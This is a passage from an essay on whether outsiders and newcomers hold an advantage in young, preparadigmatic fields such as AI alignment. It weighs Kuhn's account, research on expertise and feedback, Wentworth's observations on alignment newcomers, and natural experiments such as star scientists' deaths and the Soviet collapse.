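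A young field may have no tenured posts, but Akerlof and Michaillat think their model also fits hiring, grants and journals. An earlier version of their paper, *Beetles* (2017), applies it to hierarchical organizations, where the same bias can let people with the worse view take over the top positions. If a few funders pay for most of a young field's work, as may be true of AI alignment, then the relevant σ is the share of those funders who hold the better view. If there are only three or four funders, σ changes a lot when one of them switches views.

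The model contains no outsiders, since every new scientist inherits a supervisor's paradigm. New scientists therefore strengthen whichever side is already winning. One of the historical cases does involve an outsider, the Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker. In 1887 he argued in an economics journal that an economy could have more productive capacity than it needed to meet demand for its goods. A Harvard professor replied that the idea was absurd. Eight years later, Crocker complained in a book that no professional economist had publicly accepted his theory. Economists stopped dismissing such theories only after the Great Depression and Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936.

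Crocker did what Kuhn would expect of somebody uncommitted to the rules of economics, and he got no credit for it. Entrenchment can thus both help and hurt outsiders. They have a better chance of being first to an idea when habit keeps incumbents from seeing it, but a worse chance of getting it recognized when incumbents also control publication, posts and money. (Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that this sort of bias may also explain why a specialty's newcomers publish more after one of its stars dies.) A measured success rate such as R combines the two effects, so a low R doesn't prove that the insiders were open-minded.

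### Commitments from another discipline

Kuhn's argument also depends on newcomers arriving without commitments. This is plausible for a student, but a physicist who moves into a young field at forty has spent two decades with the exemplars of physics and may be more attached to them than anyone in the new field is to any approach.

Bilalić and colleagues describe three experiments in which people carried a skill into a neighbouring task, and the results suggest that such a commitment can do harm. Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and found that deep changes to the game's structure gave experts more trouble than novices. When Hecht and Proffitt asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks. Wiley found that people who knew a lot about baseball did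 worse on a word-association test when their knowledge suggested wrong answers.

Bilalić and colleagues don't accept these results as evidence that experts are inflexible, because the participants were not experts in the tasks they were given. For that reason, the results apply to outsiders in a young field better than the chess experiments do. The results are not entirely discouraging, since the bridge experts still beat the novices at the modified game.

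*The Route to Normal Science* traces all the rival early theories of electricity partly to some version of the "mechanico-corpuscular" philosophy, which explained nature by particles in motion and guided all the science of the period. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical to the researchers rather than electrical. They shared this blind spot even though they had no common paradigm. A newcomer from another science of the time would have brought the same philosophy and would probably have left out the same fact.

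Exemplars also help by letting researchers see a new problem as an old one. Kuhn's postscript describes how Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water flowing from an opening by treating the water like a pendulum that Christiaan Huygens had already analysed, which worked because the same law covered both. Colleagues in a mature field can often tell a newcomer when such a resemblance is false, but those in a young field may be no better able to judge it than the newcomer is.

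An outsider's chance of seeing what insiders miss therefore depends more on having a different background than on being new. Most of a new field's researchers come from a few disciplines, and a newcomer from one of these probably shares the incumbents' assumptions. Someone from a more distant discipline may not, but brings other assumptions that could be just as wrong.

### Whether there is anything to escape from

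One objection is that young fields have too few incumbents and too much open disagreement for entrenchment to matter. Kuhn's own description partly supports this, since most of the early electricians read one another's work. The profession ignores people who cling to older views once a paradigm wins, but before then it barely exists. A researcher who dislikes one school can join another or start a new one. Influence within a field can also spread the truth. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (2015) points out that if at least some scientists respond to evidence, one would expect the views of connected scientists to converge on the right answer, though influence might also slow this convergence.

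This objection holds for any alternative that one of the schools already defends. A newcomer who sees what one school has missed may only be repeating what its rivals have said for years. The objection is weaker for assumptions that every school shares, because disagreement about everything else makes them easy to overlook. It also does little to address the worry about gatekeepers, since researchers from rival schools may still have to apply to the same funder.

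Only Kuhn's kind of entrenchment, the attachment of a whole community to one set of rules, strictly requires a mature field. Personal fixation can occur at any stage, though it is probably stronger where there are more solved problems to learn from. Gatekeeping depends on weak tests and on who controls money and posts, so it can occur in a field's first decade or after several centuries. Commitments that researchers bring from other fields probably do the most harm in young fields, where most people trained elsewhere and few colleagues can correct them. If outsiders have a greater advantage in young fields, the reason is unlikely to be that incumbents there are more entrenched in Kuhn's sense.

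## What newcomers lack when a field has no shared exemplars

Even when incumbents are stuck, a newcomer has to learn enough to improve on their work, find a problem worth solving and persuade others that the solution is right. An established field helps with all three, even while its paradigm is failing. In *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn writes that scientists who face severe and prolonged anomalies may start to lose faith, but "do not renounce the paradigm that has led them into crisis". They keep teaching it and judging results by its standards. A physics student in 1923 could learn the old theory from textbooks in a few years, hear from any atomic physicist where it was failing, and expect wide agreement if somebody fixed it.

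### What goes missing without a paradigm

Newcomers to a field without shared exemplars have no short set of solved problems to learn from. They can read everything, which is slow, or join a school and learn its version of the subject. Joining a school is quicker, but they also take on its commitments, and being free of those was supposed to be their advantage.

Newcomers also have no list of known failures to work on. A mature field accumulates one even though its normal science "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory", as Kuhn writes in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, because shared expectations make anomalies easy to notice. Where schools expect different things, a result that troubles one may look ordinary to another, so no common list forms. A newcomer then has to guess which problems matter, and may also spend a year on an approach that others have already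 tried and dropped, since researchers seldom publish their dead ends.

The lack of common standards hurts newcomers later, once they have a result to be judged. When Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured electrical attraction in the 1780s, several contemporaries had already predicted the result, and Kuhn says it surprised no one. Anyone who knew the theory could see that the experiment had worked, whoever had done it. Kuhn contrasts it with earlier electrical experiments, whose meaning became clear only in retrospect, to people who had a later paradigm. A stranger who did one of those earlier experiments well had little chance of getting credit for it.

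### How long it takes to reach the frontier

In 1972 the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton predicted that newcomers would take longer to start contributing in less codified fields. *Codification* is the degree to which researchers have compressed a field's knowledge into compact, teachable theory. Oromaner (1981) sets out their argument in *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession*. In a codified field such as physics, beginners learn a few powerful theories and can soon contribute. In a less codified field they have to spend years mastering a mass of facts and low-level theories, so "experience should count more heavily". Zuckerman and Merton add that it is harder in such fields to tell what a true contribution is, so readers pay more attention to who the author is and overlook work by people they haven't heard of.

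The evidence gives little support to their view, which implies that newcomers to a preparadigmatic field are at a disadvantage both in producing good work and in getting it noticed. In 1979, Stephen Cole compared scientists in six fields and found that young psychologists were about as likely to make important discoveries as young physicists and chemists. Physicists and sociologists made their first significant contributions at about the same age. Across all six fields, citations per scientist rose from 7.5 for those under 35 to 9.1 for those aged 40 to 44, and fell to 5.7 for those in their fifties.

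But Cole's comparison is a weak test of the prediction. He used citations to measure quality, but Oromaner cites a study of high-energy physics in which two-fifths of references were perfunctory. Cole also compared people by age, and a 34-year-old sociologist in a university department has usually spent ten years on sociology and is hardly a newcomer. Finally, sociology in the 1970s had its own journals, degrees and literature, so it was much more established than a field in its first decade.

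A rival argument suggests that young fields should be easy to enter. In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (2010), the economist Benjamin Jones describes what he calls the *burden of knowledge*: as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so scientists train for longer and specialise more narrowly. Researchers published 941,000 journal articles in 2006, and the number was growing by 5.5% a year, which doubles it every 13 years. If a scientist has time for Q papers out of a total of N, the share they know is

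s = Q/N,

and with Q fixed this share shrinks by about 5.5% a year too. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work rose by almost six years, and the age at which they finished their doctorates rose by more than four. Jones also looked at scientists whose early careers the world wars had interrupted. They finished their education unusually late and made their great discoveries unusually late, which suggests that they had to make up the missed training.

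Jones writes about fields that deepen over time, but his argument implies that a field with little accumulated knowledge should take little time to learn. He adds in a footnote that a Kuhnian revolution may temporarily reduce how much a scientist has to know. The blog post *against the burden of knowledge* goes further, arguing that new discoveries often replace old knowledge completely and so reduce the training needed. One reader replied that this helps only later generations, because whoever builds the new theory has to master the old one to explain why the new one is better.

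The two arguments are about different quantities, so both could be true. The time T that a newcomer needs to reach the frontier is roughly

T = N/c,

where N is now the number of results worth knowing and c is the number a student can learn in a year, which rises with codification. Suppose that a mature field has 5,000 such results and good textbooks let a student absorb 1,000 a year. The student needs five years. A young field might have only 400, but if they lie scattered among quarrelling papers and a student can work through 100 a year, the young field still takes four years to learn.

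### Physicists in the quantum revolution

Physics in the 1920s and 1930s allows a rough test between two explanations, codification and the burden of knowledge, because the amount worth learning changed quickly. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) calculated the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning work. Early achievement grew rarer in chemistry through most of the century, but in physics it first became more common. By their smoothed estimates, people aged 30 or under did 31% of the prize-winning physics of 1923. The share done by people aged 40 or under was 78% in 1934 but had fallen to 19% by 2000.

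| Share or tendency in physics | Peak year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning work by age 30 | 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Prize-winning work by age 40 | 1934 | 1924–1944 |
| Prize-winning work with an important theoretical part | 1933 | 1925–1942 |
| Laureates with a doctorate by age 25 | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
| Leading papers citing mostly recent work | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

Both arguments can explain the peak. Under the burden-of-knowledge argument, quantum mechanics helped the young by making much of classical physics less useful. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, and at 23 he produced matrix mechanics. Under the codification argument, the young did well because the new theory was compact and students could learn it quickly. This explanation fits the years after 1927, when the theory had firm foundations,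 better than the confused years before. The intervals in the table are too wide to show which argument is right.

Physics stayed highly codified in later decades, but its laureates did their prizewinning work at older ages. For work done since 1985, the average age was 50.3 in physics, 46.3 in chemistry and 45.0 in medicine. These differences are within the margin of error, but if codification were the main influence, physicists should have been clearly the youngest. The amount to learn therefore seems to matter more than how compactly textbooks present it, at least for changes over time.

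Theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier in life than empiricists, but the growth of theory does not by itself explain the pattern, because the same rise and fall of the young appears within each group. Jones called the episode a natural experiment in 2010. He and Weinberg later wrote, more cautiously, that their paper does not identify causes.

Kuhn would add that older physicists were too committed to the classical rules, but the citation data give some reason to doubt this. Jones and Weinberg followed individual physicists through their careers and found that the same people began citing more recent papers, with the strongest shift around 1920. Established physicists were evidently reading the new work, although that doesn't mean they could have invented it. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that the reliance on recent papers suggests older scientists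 "didn't have any advantage". That would only make them equal to the young, so something else has to explain why the young did better. A Scientific American article on the same research is closer to Kuhn's view, suggesting that established knowledge can be a hindrance in a revolution.

The young physicists also had what a newcomer to a preparadigmatic field lacks. Heisenberg had studied under Arnold Sommerfeld and worked with Max Born and Niels Bohr, all leading atomic physicists. The failures of the older atomic theory were well known, and a new theory had to match spectral lines that experimenters had already measured. The episode therefore supports the idea that newcomers gain when there is less to learn, but it comes from a field where everyone could still see what the problem was and whether somebody had solved it. It also concerns young people rather than outsiders. Heisenberg was a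 physicist by training, and the data don't show how a chemist or a philosopher of his age would have done.

### Whether incumbents' experience is worth much

Zuckerman and Merton assume that long experience in an uncodified field teaches people something. Whether it does depends on the feedback they get. In 2009 two psychologists tried to settle when to trust an expert's intuition. Gary Klein had spent much of his career admiring experts such as fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his documenting their mistakes. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. According to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, intuition becomes reliable only under two conditions:

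1. The environment is regular enough that identifiable cues go reliably with what happens next.
2. People can learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is both quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, and some of the cues they used were not yet in the medical literature. A newcomer to their ward would have done much worse, even though nobody had codified what the nurses knew. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the conditions. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

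Feedback in an uncodified field can be good or poor. If it is good, veterans have real skill that newcomers can't get from books, as Zuckerman and Merton would expect. If it is poor, veterans may have learned little in twenty years, and newcomers are at less of a disadvantage than the veterans' seniority suggests. The veterans may not realise this because, as Kahneman and Klein stress, confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

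Most research gives good feedback on some tasks and almost none on others. Alignment researchers can often find out within days whether a training method changed a model's behaviour, but not whether it will still work on a far more capable system. Kahneman and Klein call the result *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for instance, may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much less good at spotting signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, a young field's incumbents probably run experiments better than a newcomer does, but may be no better at judging which line of research will matter in ten years. (The psychologists were writing about quick, intuitive judgments. Incumbents can also reason slowly and look things up, so the argument applies to their sense of what is promising more than to everything they know.)

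Newcomers to a field without shared exemplars have no better way than incumbents to check their own ideas. Suppose that 100 newcomers propose one idea each and five of the ideas are good. Researchers in a field with decent tests might approve 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. On average, that is 4 good ideas and 9.5 bad ones, so about 30% of the approved ideas are good. Researchers in a field where no one can tell good ideas from bad might approve half of each, or 2.5 good ideas and 47.5 bad ones. Only 5% of the approved ideas are then good, the same share as among all the proposals, even though the newcomers were equally inventive in both fields. Incumbents in the second field can't prove their ideas either, but people will listen to them because of their reputations.

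Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. In a field without tests, a newcomer's quickest feedback is usually the approval or disapproval of senior colleagues. If those colleagues are wrong, the newcomer learns their errors and thinks this is progress.

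### The same few ideas

Newcomers to AI alignment also tend to propose the same few ideas, according to the alignment researcher John Wentworth in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022). He was answering a proposal to fund nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research, as a venture capitalist backs many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. That works if the bets are independent, and he thinks they aren't. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI system to help align AI. People who know less of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Those with a taste for theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. Wentworth himself started with a variant of this idea.

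If 75 of 100 newcomers bring the same idea, funding all 100 yields at most 26 different ideas. The 75 probably think alike because they share habits from their old discipline. The cause can't be fixation from practice, which Luchins produced in his water jug experiments, because these newcomers have had no practice in alignment. If so, an outsider from a different discipline would add more variety, which was part of the thinking behind Refine, a 2022 programme for people with unusual approaches to alignment.

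Wentworth estimates that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. That is as long as many doctorates take, though the field has far less to learn than physics. He thinks people move faster if they look for holes in their own plans, and that philosophers are unusually quick. He guesses that progress is slower at organisations committed to one research agenda, which fits the worry about learning a young field by joining a school. That summer he had been training about a dozen people in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and he thought it had saved the typical participant around three years. He calls all of this subjective and tentative.

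Readers of the post disagreed about whether the ideas were bad. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable idea, but a whole research topic and not yet a plan. On that view, 75 newcomers who share the idea might still pursue it in 75 different ways. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher, so at least one leading lab did not consider the idea a beginner's mistake.

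Quintin Pope, who also works on alignment, objected that the field dismisses ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons, because it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments. Wentworth replied that in a preparadigmatic field nobody will prove that an idea works or that it fails, and that most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work and move on. This is sensible advice for someone who is good at judging which ideas are unlikely to work. But by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, nobody in alignment, including Wentworth, has had the feedback needed to develop that judgment about long-term success.

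Radford Neal worried that the field may need someone to see that the standard objection to an old idea is mistaken, and that newcomers are less likely to question the objection if they hear it from a mentor than if they read it in a paper. Wentworth answered that he gives the people he trains little direct feedback and prefers them to criticise each other's plans, so that they won't defer to him. This addresses deference to one mentor, but peers who have all read the same essays may still agree on the same mistake.

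The five-year estimate has a similar weakness, because Wentworth judges that newcomers have matured when their projects seem plausible to him. His impressions can't show whether they have learned what works or only what experienced people in the field believe. His observation that newcomers repeat each other is more reliable, since one can count repeated proposals without knowing which are good. But it doesn't show whether insiders' ideas are more varied, and one commenter on the post argued that in the early phase of any field, insiders are the ones whose ideas are too much alike.

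### Adding up the advantages and handicaps

A newcomer's net advantage over an incumbent of similar ability can be written as

A = F + M − K − C.

F is the gain from being free of commitment, and M is the gain from bringing methods from elsewhere. K is the loss from missing knowledge, and C is the loss from having difficulty checking good work and getting it recognized. Each term measures a difference between the two people, so C includes only the extra difficulty a newcomer has. The sizes in the table below come from reasoning, not data.

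| | Normal science | Crisis | Preparadigmatic field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from commitment (F) | Small | Large | Small to medium |
| Imported methods (M) | Small, occasionally large | Medium | Medium to large, but unreliable |
| Missing knowledge (K) | Large | Medium | Small to medium |
| Checking and recognition (C) | Small | Small to medium | Large |
| Net advantage (A) | Usually negative | Often positive | Could go either way |

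In normal science the rules mostly work, so newcomers gain little from being free of them, and they have years of training to catch up on. An imported technique can outweigh these disadvantages on a particular problem. In a crisis, freedom from the rules is more valuable and some old knowledge is less so, but outsiders can still use known failures and shared standards to show that a solution works. Kuhn had this case in mind, and it is the most favourable of the three for outsiders.

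The preparadigmatic column is the least certain. A newcomer's freedom is worth less there than in a crisis, because no single set of rules binds the people already in the field. Imported methods have few local rivals, but few people can tell when those methods don't fit. The value of imported methods, M, is close to zero for a new graduate and for someone whose discipline already supplies most of the field. The entry for missing knowledge would be small if newcomers needed only what is in print, but Wentworth's five years suggest that they need a good deal more.

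Adding the terms is a simplification, because if nobody can recognize a good idea, nothing newcomers produce will count as a contribution, however much freedom they have or however many methods they import. C therefore probably matters most in a young field, and it varies a great deal from one young field to another. An early electrician who had a new way to store charge could demonstrate it with a shock, but someone with a new theory of how to align a system that doesn't exist yet has no such demonstration. Newcomers should do better in young fields where they can show that their ideas work.

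## How outsiders fare in established fields, and how the pace of change alters it

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on researchers' careers, but unexpected events can partly substitute for one. When a leading biologist dies in mid-career, a small field loses its most powerful incumbent. When the Soviet Union collapsed, decades of unfamiliar results reached mathematicians elsewhere and sped up some areas of mathematics much more than others. Both events happened in established fields, so they can't settle what happens in young ones, but they let us measure some of newcomers' advantages and handicaps instead of guessing at them.

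### When a leading scientist dies

Planck's remark about opponents dying concerned who accepts an idea. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) asked a related question, who contributes to a field. They began with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5% of the profession, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61.

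They then defined each star's subfields. They took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the place biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they used the software behind PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find articles on similar subjects, which together formed one subfield. The software compares titles, abstracts and keywords but does not use citations or co-authorship, so a subfield could include people the star had never met. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. The software found 72 articles related to his paper on how budding yeast forms spores. That is a typical number, so these subfields are far smaller than fields such as genetics or immunology.

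Activity in a subfield usually rises for some years and then declines, whether or not anybody dies. To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues matched each star's paper with papers from the same journal and year by stars who were still alive. The living stars had to be within five years of the dead star's age, and the papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The effect of a death is the difference between two changes:

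effect = (after − before, where the star died) − (after − before, where the star lived).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It assumes that publications in the two groups of subfields would have followed parallel trends if nobody had died, and they did follow parallel trends until the deaths.

After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, not counting the star's own papers. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the overall rise of 5.2% was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Both changes grew over time, and by the fifth year the extra papers from non-collaborators made up for those the co-authors no longer wrote. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, followed the same pattern.

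The additional papers were unusually good, at least as measured by citations. The percentages below are calculated from the study's estimates.

| Citation rank among all biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, below the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, below the top 1% | +26% |
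| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are indistinguishable from zero. If the deaths had only made room for more papers of the usual quality, the figures in every row would have risen by about the same percentage.

Most of the growth came from non-collaborators who had published little or nothing in the star's subfield, rather than from the star's old rivals. Azoulay and colleagues found this by calculating what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to the subfield. Only about 1% of the articles in these subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time, so the entrants were not usually beginners. The study could identify authors only if they had NIH grants or posts at American medical schools, so the entrants it describes were established biomedical researchers who had been working on something else.

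Most of them were therefore newcomers to a subfield but not outsiders. A geneticist who moves to a neighbouring problem already knows most of the techniques, can publish in the same journals and can expect reviewers to recognize a good experiment. A physicist who enters a field with no shared standards has none of these advantages.

The entrants worked on the subfields' central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers that did cite such work didn't increase. The new papers also drew on more recent research. The entrants' advantage seems to have come more from imported methods than from Kuhn's freedom from failing rules. Azoulay and colleagues regard modern biomedicine as normal science, since molecular biology has given it a unifying framework, and they found no sign that the entrants had overturned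 the subfields' basic assumptions. Newcomers can therefore do valuable work in a mature field that isn't in crisis, which Kuhn's claim neither predicts nor rules out.

However, the study doesn't show that newcomers were more successful per person than insiders, because it counts papers and leaves out people who tried to enter and failed. Those who did enter had presumably chosen problems they thought they could contribute to. They also didn't publish more in total than comparable scientists, so their papers in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written in other subfields.

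### What kept the entrants out

If entrants had good ideas all along, the stars' reputations probably held them back more than the stars' direct control of money or journals did. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had served on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three had edited journals. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, compared with 4% for a star with fewer. Splitting the stars by their funding gives a larger gap, 18% against 1%. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field.

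A star's death did not open every subfield equally. To find out why, the analysis took only the subfields of the more heavily cited stars and split them at the median on six features. Two features measured intellectual coherence, by how similar a subfield's articles were to the star's paper and by how often those articles cited one another. A third measured social closeness by how often two co-authors of the same person had also written with each other. The other three concerned the power of the star's surviving co-authors. One of these used the number of editorials those co-authors had written as a proxy for their influence over journals, because data on editorial boards were hard to obtain.

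| Feature of the subfield | Rise in papers by non-collaborators where the feature was weaker | Rise where it was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on closely similar subjects | 22% | 7% |
| Articles citing the subfield's own work | 17% | 10% |
| Tightly knit co-authors | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's co-authors | 16% | 9% |
| The star's co-authors on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding held by the star's co-authors | 19% | 9% |

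All six comparisons point the same way, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The differences are not statistically significant for the two measures of intellectual coherence or the one measure of social closeness. The 8% fall is also indistinguishable from zero, because few subfields had allies of the star on grant panels. The deaths were close to random, but coherence and powerful allies were not, so coherent subfields may have differed from others in ways that nobody measured.

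A small rise in entry by outsiders after a star's death is also ambiguous. In the subfields of lesser stars, Azoulay and colleagues take it to mean that the star had deterred few people, while in coherent subfields they take it to mean that something else still kept people out. Both readings are reasonable, and limiting the second comparison to famous stars makes it more plausible that there were people to deter. But a small rise in a coherent subfield could also mean that outsiders had been entering freely before the star died.

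If the barriers are real, they have mixed implications for young fields. A young field split into rival schools that disagree about questions and methods is not coherent, so outsiders should find it easier to enter. But young fields are also often small, with members who all know one another and depend on a few sources of money, and those features were associated with less entry. The comparison with the loosely connected subfields is also imperfect. Biologists in those subfields worked on more varied topics but agreed on most fundamentals, so an entrant could still prove a point to everyone with a good experiment.

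Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is just beginning, because it lets researchers build on shared assumptions and methods. They add that the prospect of controlling a field might encourage people to take the risk of founding one. They have no evidence on either point, since all the subfields they studied belong to an established science, but the first suggestion resembles Kuhn's view of how a paradigm helps. A field that admitted every new approach might never agree on enough to make steady progress.

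### When new results arrive quickly

Young fields often change quickly. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, found that in mathematics, fast change favoured specialists over people with broad knowledge, who can combine ideas from several places. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in every subject but were further ahead in some, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis. Their government restricted travel and stopped them from publishing abroad, so mathematicians elsewhere knew little of this work. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that a problem had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might be able to help, and then learned from a Soviet visitor that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

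The study dates the collapse from 1989 and follows 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. Each had published at least four papers before the collapse. Teodoridis and colleagues measured how widely each person had spread those papers across the 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics:

diversification = 1 − √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₃₃²),

where each p is the share of the person's papers in one subfield. Somebody who published only in one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Generalists are those in the top tenth, with scores above 0.29. They also ranked the subfields by how much Soviet mathematicians had contributed, and used the ranking to decide who worked in areas that sped up after 1989 and who worked in slower ones.

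Comparing specialists with generalists after 1989 would not be enough, because the two groups might have differed all along. Comparing each group with its own past would not be enough either, because mathematics as a whole was changing. The study therefore subtracts three times. If ΔS and ΔG are the changes in specialists' and generalists' output after the collapse, the estimate is

(ΔS in faster areas − ΔG in faster areas) − (ΔS in slower areas − ΔG in slower areas).

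Comparing changes removes lasting differences in talent. Subtracting the generalists' change removes anything that affected everyone in an area equally, such as a rise in interest. Subtracting the same gap in slower areas removes anything that helped or hurt specialists throughout mathematics. The remainder should be the effect of the faster pace on specialists relative to generalists.

Teodoridis and colleagues counted each paper as one plus the number of citations it later received. On this measure, specialists in slower areas produced about 22% less than generalists after the collapse. Specialists' output relative to generalists was about 83% higher in faster areas than in slower ones. Generalists in faster areas produced about 37% less than generalists in slower ones.

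The 83% compares two ratios, so it is easy to misread. The table below combines the three estimates, setting the output of generalists in slower areas at 100. The figures adjust for each group's record before the collapse.

| | Slower areas | Faster areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |
| Specialists relative to generalists | 0.78 | 1.43 |

The ratio of specialists' performance to generalists' was 83% higher in faster areas than in slower ones, but specialists in faster areas did only about 43% better than generalists there. Much of the difference between the ratios came from generalists, who did 37% worse in faster areas than in slower ones. Specialists did about 16% better in faster areas.

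Teodoridis and colleagues explain the result by how researchers find new combinations of ideas. In a slow area, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations of what they already know, and a generalist can bring in something from elsewhere. In a fast area, new material keeps appearing. Specialists know which gaps it might fill, while generalists have to keep up with several subjects at once. Other mathematicians' choices of collaborators then widen the difference. With slower areas again as the baseline, specialists in faster areas gained up to 46% more collaborators relative to generalists. Generalists in faster areas had 31% fewer collaborators than generalists in slower areas.

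Soviet mathematicians also emigrated after the collapse, so competition for jobs might have hurt generalists more than the new results did. But the pattern also appears among mathematicians in Japan, where there is no record of such immigration, and there was no sign of the change before 1989. The result for slower areas is harder to explain, because the 22% figure describes how the gap changed after the collapse, when supposedly little had changed in those areas. Perhaps generalists there were borrowing Soviet results from other parts of mathematics, in which case the new material helped generalists in slower areas and specialists in faster ones.

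The study is evidence against the assumption that a fast-moving young field favours breadth. An outsider who keeps working in physics while following a new field may fall behind people who work on it full time, and potential collaborators may notice. The faster the field moves, the more this divided attention could hurt. An outsider who leaves physics entirely has a better chance, because the disadvantage in the mathematical case comes from dividing one's effort, not from having started elsewhere.

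The evidence is not decisive, though, because generalists are not outsiders. A mathematician who wrote five papers in Fourier analysis and five in integral equations scores just over 0.29, enough to count as a generalist in the study, but is an experienced insider in both subjects. The study also left out anyone with fewer than four earlier papers in theoretical mathematics, which excluded most newcomers and nearly everyone trained in another discipline.

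All these areas were also mature and highly codified. The Soviet results were proofs, which a specialist could check and then rely on. New results in a field without shared standards may turn out to be wrong or irrelevant, so someone who reads all of them may gain less. A preparadigmatic field can produce many new papers each month but little that anyone can safely build on. In that case it would resemble the slower areas of mathematics more than the faster ones.

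### When change makes old skills less valuable

The Soviet papers added to what specialists knew without making it obsolete. Teodoridis and colleagues say that a scientific revolution might be different, because it challenges the knowledge that specialists rely on. Machine learning went through something like a revolution after 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet showed how well neural networks with many layers could perform. This approach, called deep learning, soon displaced older statistical methods.

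Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the field's two leading conferences in the decade before 2013. Each year they scored how similar the text of a researcher's new papers was to that of their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After the shift, researchers who scored ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Researchers who normally published a lot, or who worked in long-standing teams, changed direction least.

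This differs from the usual pattern, in which researchers who move away from their earlier work face a "pivot penalty". Bao and colleagues compare their result with the star-death study and argue that incumbents who stay but don't adapt leave an opening for lower-status people similar to the one left by a star's death.

The effect is modest. About a fifth of it came from the declining popularity of old topics. When the researchers matched persistent scientists with similar but more flexible ones, the difference was only about one percentile point and not statistically significant. The study covers only people who were already publishing at the leading conferences, so it compares more and less flexible incumbents and leaves out newcomers such as a physicist who entered machine learning in 2014.

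The shift to deep learning also does not show that expertise had lost its value. Researchers whose earlier work was close to deep learning published more after 2013. Yann LeCun, who helped found a new conference for the subject that year, had worked on neural networks since his doctorate. He and the other pioneers had worked outside the mainstream, but they knew more about deep learning than almost anyone. A generalist in 2011 would have struggled to catch up with them.

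The pace of change therefore matters less than what the new results do to existing knowledge. If they add to it, as in mathematics, experienced specialists can use them first. Newcomers have less to catch up on when new results replace what was known, though the people who gain most may be specialists in an approach that others had neglected. Both can happen at once in a young field, since a result that strengthens one school can make another's methods obsolete. To benefit, an outsider has to guess which school's methods will become obsolete.

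### Teams of beginners

Neither natural experiment includes a young field, so a study of all of science might be more useful. *Beginner's Charm* uses 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020 and finds that papers tend to be more disruptive when more of their authors have never published before. The question here is whether this tendency is stronger or weaker in young fields.

The study doesn't test this, but it reports the correlation between the share of beginners and disruption for each of 19 broad disciplines. The correlation is positive but small in all of them. Across the whole dataset it is 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how papers rank on disruption.

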